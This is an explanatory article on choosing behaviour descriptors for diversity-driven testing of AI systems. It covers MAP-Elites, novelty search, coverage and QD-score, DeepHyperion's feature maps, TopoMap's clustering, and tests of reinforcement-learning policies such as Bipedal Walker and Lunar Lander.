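# Choosing behaviour descriptors for diversity-driven testing of AI systems

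## What a behaviour descriptor is and how a search uses it

Diversity-driven testing means searching for many different failures in an AI system, such as a language model, a driving system or a program that controls a robot, instead of the single worst one. A search algorithm generates inputs, runs the system on them and keeps the tests that differ from those it already has. To decide whether two tests differ, it uses a behaviour descriptor, which is a function that turns each test, or what the system did on it, into a few numbers or categories. Two tests with the same descriptor value count as the same kind of test, even if they look different to a person.

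Testers want variety because a raw count of failures can mislead. *Search-based Testing of Vision Language Models for In-Car Scene Understanding* (2026) gives the example of failing scenes that differ only in a slight rotation of a piece of luggage. Testers learn little more from a hundred such scenes than from one. In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues similarly argue that developers of trained control programs learn less from a long list of inputs that all lead to similar car crashes than from a short list of different faults.

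The methods come from evolutionary computation, which improves solutions by repeated mutation and selection. Roboticists in that field wanted many good ways for a robot to walk, so that a damaged robot could switch to another gait. A search that returns many different solutions, each the best found of its kind, is called quality-diversity search. It has since spread to AI safety. *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (Hedayatian and Nikolaidis, 2025) lists red teaming (deliberately searching for inputs that make a system behave badly) among the current uses of quality-diversity search. Meta used a quality-diversity algorithm to find adversarial prompts for its Llama 3 language model, according to *Quality Diversity Algorithms*, a page from the French computing laboratory Loria.

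### The search as a formal problem

Let x be a test. Running the system on x yields a fitness f(x), a number that ranks tests, and a descriptor value d(x), a point in a behaviour space B. Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues (2020), in *Quality-Diversity Optimization*, state the aim as a separate optimisation for every point of that space:

for each b in B, find x*(b) = arg max f(x), subject to d(x) = b.

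In words: for every kind of behaviour, find the test with the highest fitness that produces it.

In robotics, x is usually the controller that the search is meant to improve. Mazouni and colleagues instead test a fixed controller and let x be the situation in which it starts. They use the total reward that the controller collects as fitness and search for low values, because a bare pass or fail does not distinguish a near miss from an easy success and so would give the search too little guidance. They record pass or fail separately. The definitions below flip the sign of the reward, so a higher fitness means worse performance by the system.

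When the descriptor measures behaviour, d(x) is unknown until the system has run on x, so a search cannot pick a point in B and write a test that lands there. Many tests may also share one value, so varied inputs do not guarantee varied behaviour. *Quality-Diversity Optimization as Multi-Objective Optimization* (2026) stresses that quality-diversity search needs its own algorithms because it measures diversity in the behaviour space rather than in the space of solutions. These algorithms alter existing tests and check where the altered copies land. They rely on the hypothesis, which Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues call central to the field, that good solutions for nearby descriptor values tend to be similar, so finding them together is quicker than finding each alone.

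### Novelty search and MAP-Elites

Novelty search is the older of the two algorithms on which most later work builds, and it leaves fitness out. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, score each candidate x by its mean distance to its k nearest neighbours in behaviour space:

ρ(x) = (1/k) · [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)],

where μ₁ to μₖ are the neighbours. The algorithm looks for these among the current candidates and in a permanent archive of earlier ones. With k = 2, a candidate whose neighbours lie at distances 0.1 and 0.3 scores 0.2; one with neighbours at distances 2 and 4 scores 3. If the score exceeds a set threshold, the candidate enters the archive. The highest scorers become the parents of the next generation, and the cycle repeats. Because the archive remembers where the search has been, returning to an old behaviour brings a low score.

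Lehman and Stanley tested novelty search on simulated robots in two mazes full of dead ends, some of them close to the goal. Their descriptor was the robot's final position. In the harder maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, while a search that rewarded closeness to the goal succeeded in 3 because it kept driving robots into the dead ends.

Lehman and Stanley then varied the descriptor, and these experiments are more relevant to testing than their main result. A descriptor based on final position treats two robots as identical if they stop at the same spot, even if they took different routes. This conflation, as they call it, did no harm in the maze. The search still solved the maze consistently when a coarse grid let it recognise only four behaviours. But when they used distance from the goal as the descriptor, which merges places on opposite sides of the maze, success dropped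 to 11 runs out of 40. Which behaviours the descriptor merged mattered more here than how many. When they opened the outer walls, the descriptor had the opposite problem of distinguishing too much. Robots could score as novel by stopping at ever new points in the empty space outside, and novelty search solved the maze in 5 runs out of 100.

MAP-Elites, short for Multi-dimensional Archive of Phenotypic Elites, brings fitness back. Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, have the user choose the dimensions of the descriptor and cut each into intervals, which divides the behaviour space into cells. The search begins with a batch of random candidates, puts each into its cell and keeps the best where several fall together. It then repeats four steps:

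1. Select a filled cell at random and take its occupant, the elite, as the parent.
2. Mutate a copy of the parent, or combine it with another elite.
3. Evaluate the new candidate, which gives its fitness and its descriptor value.
4. Place it in the cell for that value if the cell is empty or the newcomer has the higher fitness. Otherwise discard it.

In the fourth step, a test competes only with others in its own cell. A mild failure therefore stays in the archive unless a worse one turns up in that cell, even if other cells hold much worse failures. New tests can land far from their parents, so a test derived from one kind of failure may be the first example of another. A grid is the simplest way to divide the space, but when the descriptor has many dimensions, researchers often define the cells around a fixed number of centre points instead.

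### Coverage, failure coverage and QD-score

Coverage is the share of cells that hold at least one test, the definition used in *Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026). Mouret and Clune had earlier divided by the number of cells that can be filled, which is a better denominator, but testers seldom know it. Mouret and Clune point out that a cell can stay empty either because no candidate could ever land in it or because the search did not find one that would. Coverage does not distinguish between these cases, so a search with 60% coverage may have filled every cell that can be filled.

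Failure coverage is the share of cells that hold at least one test on which the system failed. If an archive has 100 cells, of which 60 hold a test and 15 hold a failing test, coverage is 60% and failure coverage is 15%. Mazouni and colleagues report both quantities as counts of cells rather than shares. Measures under this name now serve as headline results. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026), a study of testing driving systems with a fast and a slow simulator, reports that its method had the highest failure coverage of those compared in all three driving scenarios. Failure coverage computed from a finished archive can understate what the search found, because if the fitness function can rank a clumsy success above a failure, the success may replace a failure in the same cell.

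The QD-score adds quality to the count. It is the sum, over all cells, of the fitness of the elite, with an empty cell adding zero:

QD-score = f(elite of cell 1) + f(elite of cell 2) + … + f(elite of cell n).

The sum makes sense only if fitness cannot be negative, since otherwise filling a cell could lower the score. It also combines variety and quality in one number. AIhub's *Benchmarking quality diversity algorithms on neuroevolution for reinforcement learning* (2022) notes that a large, varied population of weak solutions can score the same as a small population of good ones.

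An archive can also fill every cell and still contain poor solutions. *Quality Diversity* (2016) describes maze experiments that divided the behaviour space into 1,024 cells worth up to 1,000 points each, so a perfect archive would have a QD-score of 1,024,000. Most MAP-Elites runs in the easiest maze scored between 950,000 and 1,000,000. Three runs filled every cell but scored only about 421,000, 680,000 and 791,000, because many cells held robots that had never left the dead end around the starting point.

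### Input, behaviour and failure

A descriptor can describe the input, what the system did with it, or how the system failed. Papers often report "diverse failures" without making clear which of these varied.

Descriptions of the input use properties of the test itself. In one scenario from Sorokin and colleagues, a pedestrian crosses in front of the car, and three numbers define the test: the car's target speed, the pedestrian's speed, and the distance at which the pedestrian sets off. These values take little compute to obtain because they are available before the system runs. They are also the same for every system tested, so they cannot reflect anything specific to one system.

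Describing behaviour requires a record of the run, such as the path a car took, the actions an agent chose or the text a model wrote. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (2025), on testing agents trained by trial and error, groups failing tests once by the configuration of the environment and once by the trace of what the agent did. *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions* (2026) uses the term "behavioural descriptor" only for a function of what happened in a run, though in wider use the term also covers descriptions of the test's specification.

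Descriptors of how the system failed come closest to what a developer has to repair. *Dynasto* (2026), a method for testing driving systems, removes duplicate failures and clusters the rest, revealing patterns such as unsafe lane changes and failing to brake. But such a descriptor is undefined for tests that the system passed, so it cannot guide a search that has not yet found a failure. This is a reason to apply it afterwards, to sort the failures found with the help of another descriptor.

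*WM-Cov* (2026), which evaluates driving tests in generated worlds, has separate measures for whether the simulator produced the conditions the tester requested, how much of the possible interaction the tests exercised, and how many unique failure modes they exposed. The argument for reporting all three together is that tests may find many failures that all belong to one narrow type.

### Six failing driving tests under two descriptors

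A constructed example shows how much depends on the choice of descriptor. A car has to keep to its lane on a simulated road, and fitness is how far it strays outside the lane, in metres. The car fails six tests, each time because it does not slow down before a bend.

| Test | Bends in the road | Sharpest bend | Speed into the bend | Edge of the lane it drifts towards | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
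| A | 1 | gentle | fast | outer | 0.8 |
| B | 1 | sharp | fast | outer | 1.2 |
| C | 2 | gentle | fast | outer | 0.9 |
| D | 2 | sharp | fast | outer | 1.6 |
| E | 3 | gentle | fast | outer | 1.5 |
| F | 3 | sharp | fast | outer | 2.0 |

A road-shape descriptor records the number of bends (one, two or three) and the sharpest bend (gentle or sharp), which makes six cells. The six tests fill all of them. Coverage and failure coverage are both 100%, and the QD-score is 8.0.

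A car-behaviour descriptor records the speed into the bend (slow, medium or fast) and which edge the car drifts towards (inner or outer). This also makes six cells, but all six tests now fall into the same one, and only F is kept. With the same car and fault as before, coverage and failure coverage are both 17%, and the QD-score is 2.0.

The descriptor also affects what the search does next. Suppose a mutation produces a seventh test, G, on a road with one gentle bend. The car enters slowly, cuts the corner and crosses the inner edge by 0.5 metres, which is a new fault. Under the road-shape descriptor, G belongs in the cell that A occupies, and MAP-Elites discards G because A has the higher fitness. With every cell full, only a larger failure on the same kind of road can enter the archive, so the search uses its remaining tests to make a known fault worse. Under the car-behaviour descriptor,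 G fills an empty cell and becomes a parent. The drawback of that descriptor is that an engineer who wants to know whether the car also runs wide on gentle bends will find only F in the archive, a road with three bends, at least one of them sharp.

The descriptor therefore both guides the search and determines the coverage score used to judge it. A team that searched by road shape and reported road-shape coverage would report full coverage despite having found only one fault. Coverage percentages based on different descriptors also can't be compared. *Loreley* (2026), on a system that evolves whole software repositories, reports final coverage between 14.1% and 17.2% on several targets. It warns against ranking them because the number of cells and the way of computing the descriptor differ from target to target.

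One remedy is to steer a search with one descriptor and measure its variety with another, since the descriptor that defines the variety a tester wants is not always the best one for finding it. *Quality Diversity* tried this in three mazes. It scored every search for variety in the compass direction that the robot mostly faced during each fifth of its run, but steered some searches by that descriptor and others by the robot's final position. Steering by direction generally worked better in the easiest maze, but steering by final position worked better in the hardest, because searching for new end points led robots out of the dead ends. A search that used both descriptors was consistently among the best in all three mazes.

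### Designed and learned descriptors

Everything so far has assumed that a person writes the descriptor. People can read hand-designed descriptors, so an engineer can check and act on one like "enters fast, drifts to the outer edge" and can also interpret an empty cell. But these descriptors only capture differences the designer thought to record. If nobody thought to record speed, no cell will separate the fast failures from the slow ones. Cully (2019), in *Autonomous skill discovery with Quality-Diversity and Unsupervised Descriptors*, observes that the choice of descriptor completely changes the kinds of solution a search returns, and that in some settings, such as a legged robot's first steps on snow or ice, the knowledge needed to choose well does not exist yet.

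The alternative is a learned descriptor, which a model computes after being fitted to data. Cully used models that compress sensor records to a few numbers, including an autoencoder, a network trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it. Learned descriptors require less foresight, though somebody still has to decide what data to record. The risk is that the compression may preserve features that are irrelevant to the test. Training a model to reconstruct camera images favours whatever fills the image, which may be the sky or the roadside trees. If the six tests above took place at different hours of the day, such a descriptor could spread them across its space according to the light, and coverage would again look high for a reason that nobody chose. Training on labelled examples does not remove the problem, because supervised classifiers can inherit the biases of their training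 data, as *Exploring Definitions of Quality and Diversity in Sonic Measurement Spaces* (2025) points out.

Some recent work falls between the two. *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity* (2026) prompts a language model to propose four relevant moments in a robot simulation, such as the first contact between gripper and object, and to write the code that extracts information at each of them. People can read the resulting descriptor line by line, but it covers only what the language model included.

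## Feature maps for testing a digit classifier and a driving system

A tester can choose the right feature and still measure it badly. For example, separating thick handwriting from thin requires a formula that calculates thickness from an image, and the result may reflect something other than thickness. *DEEPHYPERION* (Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues, 2021) presents a procedure for choosing features and checking such formulas. The paper also introduces DeepHyperion, a test generator that runs MAP-Elites on the chosen features.

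They tried both on two systems. One is a neural network that reads handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of 70,000 small greyscale images. It classifies 99.8% of the test images correctly. The other network steers a simulated car from camera images and has to keep it in the right-hand lane. The simulator, BeamNG, is based on a commercial driving game.

DeepHyperion converts a digit into curves, moves one of their control points and redraws the image, so the altered digit still looks like handwriting. It also represents a road as control points joined by a smooth curve. The fitness of a digit is the network's confidence in the right answer minus its highest confidence in a wrong one. The fitness of a road is the smallest distance between the car and the edge of its lane during the drive. Both fall below zero when the system fails, so the search looks for low values.

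### From opinions about images to numbers

First, human assessors look at example inputs, each shown with the system's response, such as the predicted digit or the car's path. Working independently, they name the features they notice and rate each one, usually on a five-level scale.

Three of the researchers assessed the digits. In a pilot of 30 images, each rated by two of them, they named three features: boldness, smoothness (the absence of sharp angles) and discontinuity (how broken the stroke is). They then met to settle disagreements of more than one level, and added rotation as a fourth feature. Afterwards they rated another 600 images, with one person per image. Zohdinasab (2024), in *Exposing and Explaining Misbehaviours of Deep Learning Systems*, puts the work at up to a minute per image, so the 600 images took at most ten hours.

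Next, the researchers wrote several candidate formulas for each feature, applied them to all 630 images and kept the formula that correlated best with the ratings. A correlation of 1 means the formula's values and the ratings rise together along a straight line, and 0 means they have no linear relation. Four assessors did the same for 440 randomly generated roads.

| System | Feature | Formula | Agreement in the pilot | Correlation with ratings |
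|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Discontinuity | Sum of the distances between consecutive sections of the digit | 100% | 0.90 |
| Digits | Boldness | Number of light pixels | 100% | 0.67 |
| Digits | Rotation | Slope of a straight line fitted to the digit's pixels | not measured | 0.43 |
| Digits | Smoothness | Average angle of the curves | 66% | 0.05 |
| Roads | Orientation | Number of 10-degree compass sectors that the road covers | 89.5% | 0.66 |
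| Roads | Complexity | Number of turns of more than 5 degrees | 87.5% | 0.63 |
| Roads | Smoothness | Smallest radius of any bend | 95.8% | 0.58 |

Agreement shows whether people mean the same thing by a word, and correlation shows whether the formula matches what they mean. The criterion for agreement is lenient, because Zohdinasab and colleagues count two ratings as agreeing if they are equal or one level apart. Two people choosing at random among five levels would agree 52% of the time. The 66% for the smoothness of digits is not far above that, and it comes from only 30 images. Rotation has no agreement figure because the assessors added it after the pilot. Zohdinasab's later dissertation gives it 100% because everyone at the meeting agreed on its meaning, which is weaker evidence than independent ratings.

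The accepted formulas also differ a lot in quality. Judging by the squared correlations, a straight-line relation accounts for 81% of the variation in the ratings for discontinuity, 45% for boldness and only 18% for rotation. All three passed because the procedure keeps the best candidate as long as its correlation is statistically significant, and with 630 images even a weak correlation can be significant. The result for boldness is middling probably partly because a large digit has more light pixels than a small one with equally thick strokes. Because the rotation formula matches the ratings so weakly, a tester who sees failures gathering at one end of the rotation axis should look at the images before concluding that the classifier has trouble with slanted writing.

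### A feature nobody could measure

Zohdinasab and colleagues dropped the smoothness of digits because people found it hard to judge and no formula captured it. Agreement between raters was low, and their disagreement adds noise that no formula can predict, so the correlation of 0.05 between formula and ratings may reflect a poor formula, poor labels or both. Agreement on the smoothness of roads was higher, at 95.8%.

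Leaving smoothness out was reasonable, since an axis that measures nothing people recognise would only inflate coverage. But the omission affects any failure that varies with smoothness. If the classifier had one fault with angular 5s and another with rounded 5s, tests exposing the two faults could compete for one cell, as tests A and G did in the driving example. The search might still find both faults, since moving control points changes a digit's corners, but it would get no reward for doing so. If it missed one, no empty cell would show the gap.

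The failure rate within a cell can suggest that a feature is missing from the map. For each cell, Zohdinasab and colleagues calculate the share of all the tests generated there that failed. They treat a cell as reliably failing if this share is above 0.8 and the lower end of its confidence interval is above 0.65. If about half the tests in a cell fail, the recorded features do not determine the outcome, and something unrecorded may do so (though cells that are too wide can have the same effect). One of the driving maps used the number of turns and the sharpest bend as its features. The search found an average of 143 failures per run, but no region of the map failed reliably, so these two features were not enough to predict when the car would leave its lane.

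### How the results change with the feature pair

The main experiment consisted of 30 one-hour runs on the digit classifier, all starting from images of the digit 5, and 10 ten-hour runs on the driving system. DeepHyperion used two features at a time, and the final maps had up to 25 intervals per feature. For driving, the researchers added two features of the car's behaviour from earlier work on driving quality: how much the steering angle varies, and the car's average distance from the centre of its lane.

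The DeepHyperion paper compares its tool with two other test generators, DeepJanus and DLFuzz. DeepJanus looks for pairs of similar inputs, one that the system handles correctly and one on which it fails. DLFuzz alters the pixels of existing images, so it could not produce roads and was used only in the digit experiment.

| System | Tool and features | Average failures per run |
|---|---|---|
| Digits | DeepHyperion: rotation and boldness | 7,292 |
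| Digits | DeepHyperion: discontinuity and boldness | 2,658 |
| Digits | DeepHyperion: rotation and discontinuity | 1,163 |
| Digits | DLFuzz | 111 |
| Digits | DeepJanus | 43 |
| Driving | DeepHyperion: distance from lane centre and number of turns | 213 |
| Driving | DeepHyperion: distance from lane centre and steering variation | 183 |
| Driving | DeepHyperion: distance from lane centre and sharpest bend | 161 |
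| Driving | DeepHyperion: number of turns and sharpest bend | 143 |
| Driving | DeepHyperion: number of turns and steering variation | 140 |
| Driving | DeepJanus | 5 |

On the digits, replacing one feature of the pair changed the number of failures found about sixfold, with the same classifier, mutations and hour of computing. The quality of the measurements did not predict how many failures the search would find. Rotation, which has the weakest correlation of the three features, belongs to both the most and the least productive pair, and discontinuity, which has the strongest, belongs to the two less productive pairs. A good correlation does still make a map easier to trust.

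For driving, the totals varied less, but the number of failing cells (cells with at least one failing test) varied widely. The pair of driving-behaviour features gave an average of 53.4 failing cells out of about 112 filled cells, while the lowest average for any pair was 10.5. The pair with the most failing cells was not the pair with the most failures. One reason is that the number of turns takes only a few whole-number values, from 0 to 8 in the maps that Zohdinasab later published, so a map that uses it has far fewer cells to fill than a map of two continuous measures. A count of failing cells therefore depends partly on the units the tester uses to measure the features.

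There are other reasons to be cautious about the success of the driving-behaviour pair. These two features came from the literature and did not go through the labelling procedure, so there is no agreement or correlation to support them. Distance from the lane centre also overlaps with the fitness function. Fitness measures how close the car came to the edge of its lane, and the feature measures its average distance from the centre, so a car that leaves its lane will tend to score high on the feature as well. The map for this pair has a clear region of likely failure, where the car drives near the edge of its lane and its steering varies widely, but part of that finding repeats the definition of failure. The map that combines distance from the centre with the sharpest bend is more informative for an engineer because it links the failures to roads with at least one very sharp turn.

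### Comparing tools on one tool's map

In all the comparisons of failing cells, the researchers placed the tests from DeepJanus and DLFuzz on the map that DeepHyperion was trying to fill. For rotation and boldness, DeepHyperion had more than 250 more failing cells than the next tool. This confirms that it spreads failures over its own features, but the other tools had different aims. DeepJanus also rewards distance between its solutions, but doesn't measure that distance on this map.

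Zohdinasab and colleagues therefore also counted failures without regard to the map, giving the totals in the table above. DeepHyperion found at least ten times as many failures as the other tools with every pair of features. This check is only partial, because a total does not measure variety. A map with 25 intervals per feature has 625 cells, so the 7,292 failures for rotation and boldness average at least eleven per cell. A more neutral comparison would have measured variety with a descriptor that none of the tools had used.

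The dissertation contains a fairer count. Zohdinasab tests an improved version of DeepHyperion that favours parents whose earlier offspring entered the archive. It also caps the fitness just below zero, so that the search does not keep replacing one failure with a more extreme one of the same kind. For the rival tools, Zohdinasab reports one count based on the tests they returned and another that includes every input they generated. On the second count, DeepJanus had about as many failing cells as the improved tool for two of the three pairs of driving features, with no statistically significant difference. One of these was the pair of driving-behaviour features, where DeepHyperion had led by 48 cells in 2021. Much of the earlier lead on driving thus seems to have come from what the researchers counted. On the digits, the improved tool stayed ahead with all three pairs.

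### Taking the features from a network

The labelling procedure works only where people can name what varies and write a formula for it. Zohdinasab reports that this was not possible for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in a thousand classes, and proposes a tool called DeepTheia that takes its features from a neural network. DeepTheia feeds each image to the network, records the activity of a late layer, and reduces this long list of numbers to two by principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. The two numbers are the image's coordinates on the map. The network can be the system under test or a separate one, such as VGG16, a general image-recognition network.

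To compare these maps with the hand-designed ones, Zohdinasab measured how far each cell mixes failing and passing tests. If a share p of the tests in a cell fail, its impurity is

1 − [p² + (1 − p)²],

which is 0 when all the tests have the same outcome and 0.5 when half of them fail. Averaged over the filled cells, impurity on the digits was between 0.031 and 0.083 for the hand-designed pairs, 0.028 with features from the system under test and 0.052 with features from VGG16. By this measure the automatic features separated failures about as well as those that the assessors had chosen.

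The result depended on a good network. With a weaker classifier, which classified only 88% of the test images correctly, impurity rose to 0.169, and cells with many failures were scattered across the map. Some of that rise would occur with any features, since a system that fails more often produces more mixed cells. But this map also had the most filled cells, 357 compared with 269 to 289 for the hand-designed pairs, so a tester who judged maps by coverage would have preferred it.

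### TopoMap: groups instead of axes

De Vita, Humbatova and Tonella (2025), in *TOPOMAP*, replace the axes with groups of similar inputs. Their method, TopoMap, needs neither experts to define features nor access to the inside of the system under test. Unlike DeepHyperion it does not generate tests. It sorts an existing dataset into groups, which then do the job of cells:

1. Compress each input to a shorter vector, called an embedding. The MNIST images, for example, shrink from 784 pixel values to 86 numbers.
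2. Group the vectors with a clustering algorithm. A common choice is K-means, which places k centres among the data and assigns each input to the nearest one.
3. Train a neural network to predict the group of an input from the original data, such as the pixels.
4. Measure how well the network separates the groups on held-out inputs, repeat the process with other compression and clustering methods, and keep the map with the best score.

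For algorithms that need the number of groups in advance, TopoMap starts with one group per class (ten for the digits). It labels each group with the most common class among its members and checks how often this label is right for new inputs. It then adds groups, ten at a time for the digits, until each extra group improves accuracy by less than about a tenth of a percentage point. This produced 90 groups for MNIST. TopoMap uses the correct labels only in choosing the number of groups, but this means the map is only as fine as needed to tell classes apart, and failures may require a finer or coarser map.

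The score in the fourth step depends on the two groups that the network finds hardest to separate. For groups A and B, the formula that De Vita and colleagues give simplifies to

score(A, B) = ½ · (share of A's inputs assigned to A + share of B's inputs assigned to B),

leaving out inputs that the network assigns to some third group. If the network places 9 of 10 inputs from A correctly and 30 of 50 from B, the score is (0.9 + 0.6)/2 = 0.75. Averaging the two shares prevents the larger group from dominating. The score of the whole map is the lowest score of any pair, so one pair of indistinguishable groups is enough to sink it.

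De Vita and colleagues applied this to six datasets: MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), speech recordings, news articles, road images with steering angles, and synthetic images of eyes. No single combination of methods was best on every dataset. The selected maps scored above 0.9 on four datasets and 0.679 on the news articles. The best map for the speech recordings scored only 0.439, which means that the network separated its hardest pair of groups less accurately than random guessing would.

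A high score shows that a network can learn the boundaries between groups, but not that the groups are meaningful. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, the winning maps combined K-means with a linear compression of the pixels. This produces flat boundaries in the space of pixel values, which a neural network learns easily whether or not the groups are meaningful. De Vita and colleagues accept that their score does not guarantee the most meaningful groups, and rely on experiments to show that the groups are useful.

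### Testing the groups on people and on planted faults

One experiment compared the network with people, who saw 15 example images from each of two groups and then sorted 20 new images into those groups. On the digits, human accuracy correlated strongly with the network's score, at 0.735. On CIFAR-10, the correlation was only 0.351 and narrowly missed statistical significance. This may be partly because the photographs' low resolution made them hard for people to recognise. People and the network may also have used different features.

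In another experiment, De Vita and colleagues tested whether the inputs that reveal a fault lie close together on the map. They retrained each system with a deliberate mistake, such as a wrong learning rate or mislabelled training data. They counted a fault as exposed by a set of inputs if the faulty copy's accuracy on that set differed significantly from the original's over 20 retrainings of each. For each fault, they ranked the groups by the share of inputs that the faulty copy got wrong more often than the original, then added groups to the set in that order until it exposed the fault.

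On average, 9% of the test inputs were enough. Random sets of the same size exposed the faults 35 percentage points less often. For faults that affected so few inputs that even the full test set did not expose them, the gap was 74 points. This figure excludes the road images, on which neither approach worked.

The comparison favours TopoMap, however, because its ranking uses knowledge of which inputs each faulty copy gets wrong, while the random sets were chosen without it. The result shows that fault-revealing inputs cluster on the map, but a tester who has not yet found the fault would not know which groups to pick. The tester could start with groups that recur across faults. On MNIST, one group belonged to the exposing set for 68% of the faults, though on CIFAR-10 the top group did so for 27%. The advantage over random choice also varied widely, from 58 points on MNIST to 12 on the road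 images and about 1 on the eye images, where almost any selection exposed the faults.

De Vita and colleagues could compare TopoMap directly with DeepHyperion's features only on MNIST. They sorted the same images both ways, with about 40 groups or cells per digit. The two maps were fairly different, with a similarity of 0.605 on a scale where 1 means that every group of one map fits inside a single group of the other. Revealing inputs made up 96% of an exposing set with TopoMap and 88% with DeepHyperion's features. Each map separated misread images from the rest more cleanly than the other on three of six digit classifiers. On this problem, which was simple enough for both approaches, TopoMap's automatic groups were thus about as useful as features that had taken three people and a round of labelling to define.

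### What a tester can no longer read

A cell on DeepHyperion's map has a description, such as thin strokes leaning to the left, so an engineer can collect more digits of that kind. A TopoMap group has only a number, so somebody has to look at its members and guess what they share. This is often easy with digits. Among the groups containing 5s, one has light slanted strokes, another has thick spread-out strokes, and a third has thick compact strokes. Most participants in the human study said they had sorted digits partly by boldness and orientation, and the assessors for DeepHyperion had named much the same features.

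Photographs are harder to group meaningfully. Three groups contain horses but differ by background, which is dark in one, white in another, and bright and outdoors in the third. De Vita and colleagues say the compression methods they used mostly preserve pixel-level appearance, and they expect embeddings designed for a particular domain to give more meaningful groups. With the current methods, if a classifier failed on horses that were lying down, the failures could be spread across several groups by background, so that no group stood out.

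Grouping inputs also loses the information that an empty cell gives on a grid with named axes. TopoMap forms its groups around existing inputs, so no group starts out empty. K-means assigns even an input unlike any in the dataset to the group with the nearest centre, without marking it as new.

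## Testing trained control policies under different behaviour spaces

A program that makes a robot walk or lands a spacecraft takes many actions before it succeeds or fails, so a tester can describe the whole run as well as the input. For a walking robot, the descriptor could record posture, the force in the joints or the distance covered. To measure how much this choice matters, Mazouni and colleagues kept the robot, its controller and the number of tests the same, and changed only the pair of measures that made up the behaviour space.

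The controllers in the study are policies, functions that map what an agent observes at each moment to its next action. The policies had been trained with reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards.

### One walking policy, four behaviour spaces

The study covers three simulated tasks that are common in research on reinforcement learning:

| Task | What a test sets | What counts as failure | Main descriptor |
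|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | The initial force on the spacecraft | Crashing or leaving the visible area | Horizontal position and vertical velocity at first contact with the ground |
| Bipedal Walker | A row of 15 obstacle types (flat, pit, steps or stump) | The robot's body hits the ground | Position relative to the goal and angle of the body, both averaged over the run |
| Taxi | Where the taxi and passenger start, and the destination | An illegal action or driving into a wall | Number of actions before pick-up, and from pick-up to drop-off |

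Mazouni and colleagues compared MAP-Elites and novelty search (which ignores fitness) with random testing and with MDPFuzz, an existing tool for testing policies. MDPFuzz mutates earlier tests and keeps those that lead to unusual sequences of states, according to a statistical model. Each method had 5,000 tests per run. The researchers repeated every experiment with 10 random seeds, reported medians, and counted behaviours on a 50-by-50 grid.

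With the main descriptors, the numbers of distinct failing tests compared with random testing as follows:

| Task | MAP-Elites | Novelty search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | up to 206% more | up to 152% more | about the same |
| Bipedal Walker | 30% more | 56% more | 17% more |
| Taxi | up to 12% more | 23% fewer | 27% fewer |

*Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) repeated the original evaluation of MDPFuzz and found that a stripped-down version usually beat the full tool. The study concluded that MDPFuzz's model of coverage does not help it find more faults. Random testing is therefore a more useful baseline here than MDPFuzz.

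For Bipedal Walker, the researchers then tried three more behaviour spaces. They built these from other hand-designed measures in earlier work on the same robot, such as the force on the joints, the angle and speed of the hips, and whether both legs are off the ground. Across the four spaces, novelty search found anywhere from about 20% fewer to 90% more failing tests than random testing. MAP-Elites varied less, finding 11.5% to 30% more.

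These figures count failing tests, not kinds of failure. In all four spaces, every method except MDPFuzz had a similar number of failing cells, and MDPFuzz had about 10% fewer. So even where novelty search found 90% more failures than random testing, the additional ones mostly fell into cells that already contained other failures. On this robot, a well-chosen descriptor helped the search find more failures but didn't make them noticeably more varied.

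### Why a quality score steadies the search

MAP-Elites uses the reward as well as the descriptor, keeping the test with the lowest reward in each cell and mutating it further. Changing the descriptor changes which tests compete with each other, but the search still moves towards runs that go badly. Novelty search uses only the descriptor, so it finds many falls if unusual descriptor values tend to accompany them. Otherwise, it finds unusual ways of walking successfully.

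Suppose a mutation puts a stump on a flat stretch, and the robot stumbles but recovers. The total reward drops, while the average posture and position hardly change. MAP-Elites places the new test in the same cell as its parent and, because the reward is lower, replaces the parent. The next mutation starts from a test in which the robot already comes close to falling. Novelty search will probably drop the same test, because its descriptor value is close to known ones and it therefore gets a low score. With a descriptor that records joint forces, the stumble might stand out, and novelty search would follow it up.

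Mazouni and colleagues give this explanation, but their experiment does not isolate it because the two algorithms differ in other ways. MAP-Elites began with 1,000 random tests and novelty search with a population of 100, and the researchers suspect that novelty search depends heavily on its starting population. The threshold novelty search uses for adding a behaviour to the archive may also matter. They report a single threshold for Bipedal Walker, 0.005, but a threshold that suits one pair of measures may be too strict or too loose for a pair with a different scale.

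Although MAP-Elites was fairly steady across the four behaviour spaces, its gain over random testing still fell by more than half from the best space to the worst. Specialists had designed the measures in all four spaces to describe walking, so the results give little evidence of how MAP-Elites would perform with an irrelevant descriptor.

### Varied landings, similar crashes

On Lunar Lander, two measures of diversity gave opposite results. Measured by the descriptor, both quality-diversity searches had more failing cells than random testing, MAP-Elites by 189% and novelty search by 138%. Mazouni and colleagues also compared the final states of the failing runs, using the average distance from each state to its three nearest neighbours. By this measure, the failures from the two searches were up to 30% less spread out than those from random testing.

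The reason may be that the measures are taken at different points in the run. The descriptor records the first contact with the ground, but the spacecraft can touch down away from the landing pad and then has to glide to it. Mazouni and colleagues suggest that the searches found touchdowns in many places, followed by collisions with the same edge of the landscape. MDPFuzz showed the reverse pattern, with crash sites about 10% more spread out but touchdowns in similar places.

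Part of the disagreement may come from the distance measure itself, however. Adding points to a fixed area brings them closer together. For points scattered evenly over a flat area,

average distance to near neighbours ∝ 1/√n,

where n is the number of points. MAP-Elites found up to 206% more failures, or about three times as many as random testing. That alone would reduce the distance by about 43%, more than the drop the researchers observed. The flat area is a reasonable approximation, because a test on this task consists of only two numbers and the simulation was deterministic. The lower figure therefore doesn't prove that the crashes were concentrated in one place. Taking equally large samples of failures from each method before measuring the distances would give a fairer comparison. The same caution applies to Taxi, where MDPFuzz had failing states up to 50% further apart than random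 testing but had also found 27% fewer failures.

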